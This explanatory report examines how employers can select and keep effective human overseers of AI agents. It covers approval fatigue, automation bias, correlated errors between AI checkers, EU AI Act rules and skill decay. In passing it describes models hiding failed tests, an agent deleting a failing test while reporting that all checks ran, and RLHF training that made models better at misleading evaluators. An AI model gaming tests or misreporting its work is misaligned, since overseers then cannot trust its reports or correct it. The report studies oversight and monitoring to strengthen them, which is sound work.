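Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) write in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that agents produce plans, tool calls and intermediate results faster than overseers can meaningfully review them. A reviewer who spent one minute on each of 2,000 actions would need about 33 hours. Many people stop paying close attention to what they approve, which Mitchell and her co-authors call approval fatigue.

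An AI monitor can read every action an agent takes and doesn't get tired. Using one is already typical, according to *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. The monitor reviews the agent's actions and the text in which the agent plans them, and people handle the cases the monitor escalates.

*Keeping an Eye on AI*, a paper from a 2025 seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl in Germany, distinguishes three increasingly demanding ways people can make AI safer. In a handover, a person takes over when the AI fails or reaches its limits. In error detection, the person finds faulty output and decides whether to override it. In synergy, the person and the AI together do better than either would alone. Under the proposal to leave most checking to AI, people would be needed mainly for handovers.

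Even in a handover, which sounds like the least demanding of these roles, the person needs to understand the situation well enough to take control safely. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out an "irony of automation" in which operators get less practice the more a system does by itself, and so are less prepared when it fails. The cases that reach a person will also tend to be the hardest, because the monitor has dealt with the rest. An employer that leaves routine checking to AI can hire fewer overseers, but each needs better judgment than a routine reviewer.

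The employer also needs people to check a sample of what the monitor approved, because the monitor won't escalate an error it doesn't recognize. If those people accept the monitor's approvals by default, the employer learns very little from the sample.

### Whether people notice when the AI is wrong

The case for independent judgment is that an overseer must notice when the AI is wrong. This is hard to dispute, but it is less clear that hiring people with good judgment achieves it, because they also trust machines too much.

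*Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) defines automation bias as people's tendency to accept an automated system's suggestions too readily. Researchers documented it in aviation long before language models existed and have since studied it in medicine, the military, recruitment and public administration. It is hard to prevent because technical, psychological and social causes interact. A reviewer may follow the AI because its answer looks polished, they are busy, or their manager expects quick approvals.

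Expertise only partly protects overseers from relying too heavily on AI. Mitchell and colleagues review earlier research to argue that current agents wear down their overseers. They report that experienced programmers take shortcuts when supervising coding agents, such as assuming that an agent will do what its plan describes and that code is correct if it passes its tests. Experts are especially likely to rely too heavily on AI when a task falls slightly outside their field, such as when a programmer uses a new language. People are also more likely to agree with an AI if they see its answer before forming their own.

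The best objection to the premise that overseers need independent judgment is that an AI can notice problems for them. AI reviewers caught nearly all the errors in the restaurant experiment, and an AI found the biology mistake that the graders in Dong and colleagues' study had accepted. But the reviewers in the restaurant experiment had the evidence for each error on the screen, whereas an evaluator also has to notice what is missing, such as a dangerous use that none of the tests covers. Models may be good at this too, but the employer needs a way to check.

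Sometimes events reveal an AI's mistakes, as when code crashes, a forecast turns out wrong, or a customer complains. An employer that gets such feedback quickly can measure the AI's reliability without relying on anyone's judgment. But feedback on a safety evaluation may take years, or come only when an accident happens. Until then, the employer can check the AI's judgment only against that of people who haven't simply adopted its answer. The premise that overseers need independent judgment is therefore strongest for work where mistakes stay hidden for a long time.

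Employers can test for this kind of independence directly. Candidates first answer a question alone, then see an AI's answer that may be wrong, and then give a final answer. Suppose two candidates each initially disagree with the AI on 20 questions, and in each case the AI is right on 10 and the candidate is right on the other 10. The first candidate adopts 8 of the AI's correct answers and 7 of its wrong ones, and finishes with 11 right. The second adopts 6 of the correct answers and 1 of the wrong ones, and finishes with 15 right.

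The employer should report the two switching rates separately, because the AI will probably be right in most disagreements at work. Someone who always defers to the AI would then get a high total score while catching none of its errors. A real test would need far more than 20 disagreements per candidate, and supervision to prevent candidates from consulting a second model. The employer would also learn less about candidates who rarely disagree with the AI at first.

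### Whether an AI checker makes the same mistakes

The second premise is that an AI checker may share the errors of the system it checks. Developers train their models on much of the same text, with similar methods, so two models can misunderstand something in the same way. Suppose a contract requires payment by "close of business", meaning New York time, but an agent writes a payments program that assumes London time. If the checker also assumes London time, it approves the program.

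An employer can reduce this risk without adding a person by using a checker from another developer, giving the checker information that the agent didn't have, or adding a fixed rule that blocks payments above a certain sum. People also share errors, as the 12 graders did, and they can share the AI's errors if they ask the same model for its opinion before approving its work. A copier hired as a reviewer would do that, so the employer would be paying a salary for a check it already had.

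The premise therefore supports using several different kinds of check, including a person with independent judgment. That person can be useful without being better than the AI overall. Suppose a test contains 50 planted errors and the employer's AI checker finds 45. A candidate who finds 40 of those 45 adds nothing, while one who finds only 25 errors adds three if these include three that the AI missed. Employers could give extra marks for errors the checker misses, though the test would need many more than five such errors to give a reliable score.

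Recent findings make it riskier to rely on AI monitors alone. In December 2026, UK AISI reported that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. In the research behind that report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add that some are weakening faster than they had anticipated. These results come from tests of frontier models before release, so they are far more current than the experiments on people working with AI.

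OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) offers similar evidence about the reasoning that a model writes while working on a problem, which developers have so far relied on to see what the model is doing. OpenAI expects this text to become less useful for monitoring as models grow more intelligent, although it calls the measures behind that forecast imperfect.

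People wouldn't necessarily be better monitors. A person reading the same uninformative text would learn no more than an AI would, and would take much longer. But the findings make people who can get evidence in other ways more valuable. Such a person might design a scenario that gives a model a reason to misbehave, or compare an agent's report with the access records of the computer it used. Models can help with both, but someone has to decide whether the resulting evidence is good enough to trust the model.

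### Decisions that someone has to answer for

Some decisions depend on values as well as facts. If a model hides a failed test in 5 of 300 runs, the developer has to weigh the harm this could do to users against the benefit of releasing a useful product sooner. A model can set out the considerations and recommend a decision, but if the release hurts someone, a court, a regulator or the company's board will want a person who can explain the choice and face the consequences. Winter (2026) argues in *Suspicious Minds* that AI that people can't monitor undermines accountability.

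But people regularly answer for decisions that rest on someone else's judgment. A minister signs a safety regulation on the advice of engineers, and few people would want the minister to redo the calculations. Likewise, an executive could take responsibility for following a model with a good record. An organization could also settle the value judgments in advance, for instance with a rule to delay the release of any model that hides a failure in more than 1% of runs.

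The comparison with the minister holds only if the executive can question the advice and has a realistic chance of spotting a bad recommendation. Otherwise, signing only makes the executive the person to blame. *Keeping an Eye on AI* warns against making people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to do so, and warns that overseers can become scapegoats for failures by designers or employers. Rules set in advance work until a case comes up that the rule-makers didn't foresee, such as a model that hides a single, catastrophic failure.

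Accountability is a good reason to have a person make certain decisions, but it doesn't ensure the person makes them well. It also applies to relatively few decisions, such as whether to release a model or what counts as a serious incident, and hardly to thousands of routine code reviews.

Employers can select for both unaided judgment and results with AI by requiring a minimum level of unaided judgment in a supervised test, then ranking those who pass by how well they work with AI, which seems to be partly a separate skill. The minimum should depend on the job. Someone who grades AI answers that colleagues will spot-check needs less unaided judgment than an auditor whose work nobody will repeat. No one seems to have established the right minimum for either job, so an employer would have to start with a guess and compare it with how its hires perform.

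### What selection can supply and what the job must supply

A person with excellent judgment can fail as an overseer if the job is badly designed. *Keeping an Eye on AI* lists what successful monitoring and intervention require. The relevant information has to be available, and the overseer has to detect the warning signs in it and interpret them correctly. The overseer then needs the authority, skill and willingness to act, and there has to be an action that would reduce the risk.

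Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, draw on a similar list by the researcher Sarah Sterz and her co-authors. They consider an overseer effective if and only if the overseer has four things: the power to change what happens, enough knowledge to recognize and reduce risks, control over their own actions (which someone exhausted or drunk lacks), and the intention to do the job properly. On this view, strength in one area can't make up for a complete lack of another, so even a brilliant reviewer is ineffective without the power to stop a release.

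The next table combines the two lists and separates what an employer can look for in candidates from what it has to provide itself.

| What the overseer needs | What selection can supply | What the job must supply |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of the subject | People who know the field and can apply it to new cases | Training on the particular AI system, and practice that keeps skills fresh |
| Access to information | People who spot warning signs and interpret them well | Logs, test records and alerts that arrive in time |
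| Power to intervene | People willing to use it | Permission to block or stop the system, and a safe way to do so |
| Time and attention | Very little | A manageable workload, breaks and varied tasks |
| Motive | Honesty and a readiness to report bad news | Targets that don't reward fast approval, and protection for people who object |

The last two rows show the limits of hiring most clearly. People are poorly suited to long periods of passive monitoring, and no selection test finds many exceptions. An employer who picks honest candidates can undo the benefit by paying them for each output they approve. Adding a second overseer may not help either. *Keeping an Eye on AI* applied its framework to a hiring process with two official overseers, found a risk that neither would feel responsible, and concluded that the roles had to be defined more clearly.

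Faas and colleagues found that a poorly designed task can discourage capable people. They asked psychologists and computer scientists to check an AI's grading of student tests, with 20 minutes for 82 answers, or about 15 seconds each. Many participants tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They felt better about checking selectively, such as by concentrating on borderline cases or on the kinds of answer where the AI tended to award points unfairly. The study recorded how participants experienced the work, not how many errors they caught, and the grader was OpenAI's o4-mini, now an old model.

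Both lists synthesize earlier research and expert opinion. They are useful for checking that a post has nothing essential missing, but they don't show how much each factor contributes, so an employer with a limited budget can't use them to choose between better selection and better logs. If a reviewer has no time to read what they approve, the employer should probably fix that first, because a better reviewer would help little until then.

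### Subject experts and specialists in AI failures

Faas and colleagues note that overseers are usually either experts in the subject, such as radiologists who check an AI's reading of a scan, or specialists who have learned how AI systems fail. Neither their study nor the Dagstuhl framework tests which group catches more errors, so employers have to reason from what each group is likely to miss.

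A subject expert can recognize a false statement that looks ordinary to everyone else, as the biology mistake did to the graders, but may trust an agent's report that it ran all the checks. An oversight specialist would open the log and see that the agent had deleted the failing test, but might never notice that the remaining tests used the wrong drug dose.

It generally seems better to hire for subject knowledge and teach common AI failures afterwards. Knowledge of medicine or law takes years to acquire, whereas an employer can teach the typical failures in days and will have to update that training with each new model anyway. Mitchell and colleagues also cite research showing that people need solid knowledge of a field to take over when automation fails in it. This reasoning is weaker when one person oversees agents in ten fields, since nobody is an expert in all of them.

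Larger organizations can employ both. *Keeping an Eye on AI* separates oversight into three layers: one corrects individual outputs as they appear, one looks for patterns over time, and one enforces rules and contracts. The first layer has the most need for subject experts. The second suits people who know how models drift and break, because the work involves looking at trends across thousands of cases. The third needs people who understand the rules and can insist on them. A single test for all three layers would probably measure the wrong thing for at least two.

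### What EU law asks of overseers

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" AI. This covers systems for sensitive uses, such as education, asylum and criminal proceedings, and AI in regulated products such as medical devices and lifts. Two articles deal with the overseers. Under Article 14, whose current text is on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, developers must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, overseers must be able to:

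- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for problems
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output
- stop the system safely

Article 26(2) requires organizations that use the system, which the Act calls deployers, to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up version of the law, shows that the amendments of July 2026 left this sentence unchanged. The amendments postponed the obligations from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027 for the sensitive uses, and from August 2, 2027 to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products.

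Neither article prescribes a test of competence or defines what level is "necessary", so a deployer could choose overseers by interview, examination or seniority. The amendments also relaxed a related duty on AI literacy, the skills and knowledge people need to use AI sensibly. Organizations previously had to do their best to ensure their staff had sufficient AI literacy. They now have to support its development, but need not guarantee any specific level for any individual.

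The Act comes closest to requiring independent judgment in its rules on identifying people remotely, for example from their faces. At least two competent people must separately verify a match before the deployer acts on it, although the law allows exceptions in policing, migration, border control and asylum. The Act also requires "independence of judgement" from the staff of the outside bodies that certify high-risk systems. That phrase concerns conflicts of interest, such as consultancy work for the company they assess, so an assessor could satisfy it while accepting everything an AI suggests.

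Laux and Ruschemeier criticize how the Act handles automation bias. The Act requires the developer to make awareness of the bias possible, but the bias arises in the deployer's organization, where workload and management affect it. Enforcement is also difficult, because proving that an overseer relied too much on AI often requires knowing the right decision, which in many cases nobody knows. They suggest that the Act's forthcoming technical standards should refer to current research on how people work with AI, and that both developers and deployers should be accountable.

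Many overseers of AI fall outside these two articles. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a system goes on the market, except for testing in real-world conditions, so an evaluator who examines an unreleased model in a laboratory is usually not covered. For overseers who are covered, current practice seems undemanding. According to the privacy association IAPP, companies tend to point to an organizational chart and assume it satisfies Article 26(2). Results from a supervised test with planted errors, in the field the person will oversee, would be much better evidence of competence.

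## What poor selection does to oversight

A reviewer who got the job by copying an AI's answers may look competent at work. They approve outputs on time, write fluent comments, and rarely disagree with the AI checker, which is usually right. The harm comes from errors that nobody reports, so the employer will have trouble tracing it to the screening test.

No study appears to have measured whether the way employers screen overseers of AI affects how many errors those overseers later catch. The airport research comes closest. It found that screeners hired with an X-ray test did better about a year later than those hired without it. For AI oversight, the evidence covers only the separate steps between a bad hire and a missed error.

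### From a bad shortlist to missed errors

Suppose an AI checker misses 20% of the errors in an agent's work. A human reviewer then looks at everything the checker approved and catches 60% of the remaining errors, so 8% of all the errors get through. A weaker reviewer who catches only 40% of them lets 12% through. A reviewer who asks a similar model for its opinion and repeats the verdict catches none, so 20% get through.

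In the earlier example with 1,000 applicants, copiers made up 60% of the shortlist. If 60% of reviewers repeat the checker's verdict, the overall miss rate is 0.6 × 20% + 0.4 × 8%, or 15.2%, nearly double the 8% the employer expected. That assumption is pessimistic, because interviews would remove some copiers and others would do the job properly once hired.

The employer may also think the process is safer than it is. One standard way to estimate how many errors remain, borrowed from counting wild animals, is to compare what two independent searchers found. Suppose there are 1,000 errors. The checker finds 800, and a reviewer who hasn't seen its verdicts finds 600, including 480 of the checker's 800. Because the reviewer found 60% of the errors the checker found, the employer estimates that the reviewer finds 60% of all errors. That puts the total at 600 ÷ 0.6, or 1,000, which is correct.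 If the reviewer instead copies the checker, both report the same 800 errors. The same calculation then gives a total of 800, and the employer concludes that no errors remain when there are 200.

All of these figures assume that the checker and the good reviewer make mistakes independently, but some errors are hard for everyone. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for the overlap. If one checker misses a share p₁ of the errors, another misses p₂, and their misses have a correlation of ρ (rho), the share that both miss is

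p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

With miss rates of 20% and 40%, each 0.1 of correlation adds about two percentage points:

| Correlation between misses | Errors missed with good reviewers | Errors missed if 60% of reviewers repeat the checker |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.0% | 15.2% |
| 0.10 | 10.0% | 16.0% |
| 0.25 | 12.9% | 17.2% |
| 0.39 | 15.6% | 18.3% |
| 0.61 | 20.0% | 20.0% |

In the last row, the reviewer still finds 60% of all errors, but the checker has already found all the errors that the reviewer finds. At a correlation of 0.25, the reviewer catches only about 35% of the errors that the checker missed. Replacing the copiers then lowers the miss rate by about 4 percentage points, compared with 7 if the errors are independent. Good selection therefore helps less when people and models find the same things hard.

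### How often different models make the same mistakes

A reviewer who copies from a different developer's model should do better than one who repeats the checker. The advantage is smaller if the two models fail on the same cases, and several studies have found that models from different developers often do.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average; random wrong answers would have matched 33% of the time. On another leaderboard with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies. These models are now old, but if the pattern has held, current models share even more of their errors.

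A newer test, reported in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), gave a similar result. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, but the majority did not always choose that answer.

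Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, calculated how much independent information such a panel provides. Nine models from seven developers judged how pairs of sentences relate, for instance whether one follows from the other or contradicts it. The right answer was the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between two models' errors was .39, so the panel was worth

9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39) ≈ 2.2 independent votes

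When all nine models agreed, they were still wrong 9.1% of the time. Asking them to reason step by step made their errors slightly more alike. Ten people's answers were worth between 4.0 and 5.8 votes, depending on the dataset, so people also share errors, but less than the models do. Some of the models' "errors" may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences that most of the 100 people read differently.

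The overlap may be greatest in forecasting, which is closer to policy work. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of .77 between three models' errors on 568 questions, and cites a typical range of .1 to .3 for human forecasters. If everyone on a policy team consults a chatbot before giving their views, the team could lose much of the benefit of having several members.

Choosing a checker from another developer may achieve little. Gorbett and colleagues had 15 open models judge whether claims were true or false, and the models' errors had a correlation of about .25. The researchers also estimated each model's verdict from its internal activity. With one estimation method, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from .36 to .26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another method, that share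 rose slightly. The accuracy of the individual models mattered at least as much as their family.

An employer can detect some shared errors without knowing the right answers. It could ask two models whether an agent ran every required check, and separately whether the agent skipped at least one. The correct answer to only one of these questions can be yes, so if both models say yes to both, they have made the same mistake. Gorbett and colleagues use such pairs to calculate a minimum rate of shared error. The method can't detect cases where both models accept the false claim and reject the true one, because the employer can't tell those answers from correct ones.

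### People who use AI for work meant to be human

Crowd workers, who label data and answer surveys online, show how often people pass off AI output as their own judgment. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026) cites a 2023 estimate that 30 to 40% of crowd workers relied on language models to produce text. It also cites a 2025 study in which 34% of participants on Prolific, a research recruitment platform, said they used models to answer open-ended questions. The first figure is an estimate and the second is self-reported, so comparing them doesn't reveal a trend.

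The effect on quality is clearer when researchers control what workers see. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), 410 crowd workers made more than 7,000 judgments on subjective questions, some after seeing a model's suggestion. The suggestions didn't make workers faster, but workers often followed them and felt more confident in their work.

The researchers then used the workers' labels to grade the models. In some categories, a model scored as much as 0.56 higher, on a scale from 0 to 1, against these labels than against labels from people who had seen no suggestions. An employer that measures its AI's accuracy by how often reviewers agree with it could make the same mistake on a large scale. The effect is probably smaller for a bug or a wrong date, which a reviewer can check against evidence.

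A worker who copies a good model may produce better labels than one who relies on their own judgment. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), language models agreed with human coders more than 165 American crowd workers did. That is a good reason to use a model for labeling, but an employer that does so should not count those labels as a human check.

A reviewer's mistakes can also shape later models, because developers train on human approval. Mitchell and colleagues describe a possible feedback loop in which a tired reviewer approves whatever reads well, and training then rewards confident summaries and simplified plans that are easy to skim. A reviewer who repeats an AI checker's verdict would reward whatever the checker misses. Mitchell and colleagues present this as a risk and have not measured it.

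*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, a 2024 paper by Jiaxin Wen and colleagues, reported that training on human approval made models better at persuading evaluators than at being right. The models tested are now outdated, and the experiment doesn't show how common the problem is today. The result still matters for selection because developers need evaluators who can tell a persuasive answer from a correct one.

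### Whether skill lasts after hiring

Even a perfect screening test measures only what someone can do on the day they take it. Once they start the job, AI does much of the work they would otherwise practice on, so their skill may decline.

In *The Generative AI Learning Penalty*, Strömberg, Lei and Wu (2026) used 30 months of records on 26,811 secondary students in one Chinese county to compare changes in performance between those who started using AI and those who never did. After six months of AI use, homework marks had risen by 18% and the time per assignment had fallen from 64 to 45 minutes, but scores on monthly closed-book exams had fallen by 20%. Scores on the entrance exams for high school and college fell by 24% and 18%, though these declines took about two years to reach their full size.

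The losses depended heavily on how students used AI. About 81% of users finished their homework faster than the fastest students without AI, got the marks one would expect from a chatbot, and did badly in exams. Users who spent as long on homework as non-users lost little. An employer that allows AI therefore has reason to care whether its reviewers still work through the problem themselves.

These students chose when to start using AI, so some may have turned to it because they were already losing interest in school. The estimated loss after five months of use shrank from about 25% in early 2023 to about 16% by June 2025, possibly because students or teachers adapted. Most of the students were learning material for the first time, whereas an experienced auditor already knows the subject. The results are more worrying for junior reviewers, who have yet to develop the skills they are supposed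 to apply.

Short experiments can avoid self-selection by assigning AI use at random, but they provide less evidence about lasting skill. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), people randomly given AI for the first 12 problems solved fewer later problems and skipped more than people who had worked alone throughout. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) found that people who had asked for AI help with logic puzzles later solved 3.42 a minute without it, compared with 3.86 for those who hadn't asked. But participants chose whether to ask, so weaker solvers may have asked more often.

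*Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (Trattner, 2026) reviews evidence on tasks closer to oversight. In a four-week study of fact-checking, people judged claims more accurately while using AI. Their accuracy on new claims immediately after using it declined from week to week, but the study had no comparison group that worked without AI throughout. Research on pilots in automated cockpits found that skills they seldom practice fade, especially mental ones such as navigating and recalling procedures. A study of decision-making, by contrast, found no later loss of skill.

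The most direct test of professionals comes from colonoscopy, where some doctors have used AI that marks suspicious growths on the screen. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) describes a Polish study in which doctors working without AI found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of colonoscopies before their hospitals introduced AI and 22.4% afterwards. The study covered only 19 doctors. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) summarizes other published criticisms: the patients in the two periods differed in ways that affect detection, and neither the number of adenomas found per examination nor the detection of advanced growths fell significantly.

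A newer Norwegian trial found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The table shows how often the doctors found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
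|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group's detection rate changed significantly between the first and last phases. The margin of error for all 13 doctors combined makes a fall as large as the Polish one unlikely, although the two studies measured detection differently. But AI hadn't helped the experienced doctors, so they may never have come to depend on it. Three of the less experienced doctors also did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase. A small study, *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025), reported that doctors who had trained with AI performed better later.

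The evidence on professionals is therefore mixed, and finding a growth on a screen is different from judging whether a safety test was adequate. A doctor using the colonoscopy AI also still carries out the whole examination. A reviewer who reads an agent's summary instead of its code hands over much more of the task, and is more like the students who outsourced their homework.

For *How AI is transforming work at Anthropic*, Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers and interviewed 53. Some feared losing the coding skills they needed to supervise Claude, and a few deliberately solved problems without it to stay sharp. Others were unconcerned and said they no longer needed those skills or could recover them. One security engineer said Claude had proposed a solution that was "really smart in the dangerous way", which someone with less experience might have accepted.

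In the same survey, many staff said they now first ask Claude questions they used to ask colleagues, and one person put the share at 80 to 90%. Reviewers who made different mistakes when hired could start making the same ones if they all learn from the same model.

### Retesting, planted errors and practice without AI

An employer can periodically repeat the supervised test it used for hiring. A two-hour test twice a year takes about 0.2% of a reviewer's working time. Most of the effort goes into writing new items, since people remember old ones, and deciding what to do with someone whose score drops.

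A retest is much better at detecting a decline across a team than in one person. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in one reviewer's catch rate from 60% to 50%, an employer would need roughly 390 planted errors in each of the two tests. A team of 20 reviewers reaches that number with 20 errors each in each test, so the employer could notice that the team is getting worse long before it could tell which members are responsible.

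Trattner also warns against treating the gap between someone's scores with and without AI as a loss of skill, because a reviewer who does better with AI may simply have a useful tool. To detect a decline, the employer has to compare unaided scores over time, preferably alongside the scores of people who have practiced without AI.

Planting errors in live work lets the employer measure reviewers continuously, and is particularly good at revealing those who copy an AI's verdicts. The employer should include some errors that its own AI checker is known to miss. A reviewer who repeats the checker's verdicts catches none of these. One who independently catches 60% would miss all of five such errors only about 1% of the time, so even a handful is informative. If the reviewer and checker tend to miss the same errors, with a correlation of 0.25, a genuine reviewer would miss all five about 11% of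 the time, and all ten if ten were planted about 1% of the time. A reviewer who copies from a different model may catch some of the errors and be harder to spot.

Mitchell and colleagues point out that the monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance, and that an employer might later use the results for performance reviews. Reviewers who know this may start looking for planted errors instead of real ones. The researchers suggest responding to a missed error with a break, a change of task or more training, which gives reviewers less reason to game the measure than a threat of dismissal would.

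Practicing without AI is the most direct way to keep skills from fading. *The oversight paradox*, a World Economic Forum opinion article, compares this to pilots regularly flying without autopilot and argues that employers should require it rather than leave it to individuals. Mitchell and colleagues propose moving people between AI-assisted and unassisted versions of the same task, which could also reduce fatigue.

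Anthropic's staff estimated that Claude made them 50% more productive. At that rate, working one day in 20 without AI would reduce a person's output by about 1.7%. That is a small loss to accept if the practice preserves overseers' skills, but nobody seems to have measured how much practice they need. An employer can recover some of the lost output by having reviewers spend that day checking a sample of AI-approved outputs, which someone should be doing anyway.

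### Whether better tools matter more than better people

Selection may matter less than the system around the reviewer. In the earlier example, 60% of reviewers repeat the checker's verdict and 15.2% of errors get through. Replacing all of those reviewers with good ones would reduce that to 8%. The employer could instead keep them and improve the checker so that it misses 10% of errors rather than 20%, which would let 7.6% through.

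Adding a second AI checker could help about as much as hiring a good reviewer, without the salary. If each checker misses 20% of errors and their misses have a correlation of 0.25, together they miss 8%, the same share as with the independent reviewer in the example. At Kohli's average correlation of 0.39, they would miss about 10%. Further checkers would add less, because nine models provided only about two votes' worth of information.

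Adding a second human reviewer is a less reliable fix if both reviewers were selected by the same weak screen. Suppose each has a 60% chance of being a copier, and the good ones catch errors independently. Both are copiers in 36% of pairs, and those pairs let 20% of errors through. Pairs with one good reviewer let 8% through, and pairs with two let 3.2% through. The average across all pairs is 11.6%, so two reviewers chosen this way miss more errors on average than a single good reviewer and cost twice as much.

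Escalation to a senior person has a similar weakness, because an overseer who copies the AI escalates only what it flags. Better logs and explanations don't help someone who never reads them. Mitchell and colleagues accept that tools are part of the solution, but argue that explanations can mislead and that no interface can fully prevent people from tiring during long sessions.

Job design can still make a mediocre reviewer more useful. Mitchell and colleagues suggest having reviewers write down their own decision before they see the AI's, which makes it harder to simply agree and gives the employer a record to examine later. This should help reviewers who defer to AI out of habit or haste. Reviewers who are determined to copy can still ask another model for the first decision, unless the employer controls the computer.

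For routine work, where several checks overlap and mistakes are found quickly, employers with limited money can reasonably spend it on tools before selection. Selection matters more for the people who handle escalated cases, choose the checkers and decide what counts as an error, because nobody after them is likely to correct their mistakes. If one of these people relies on the same model as everyone else, adding layers of review below them will not remove the errors they all share.
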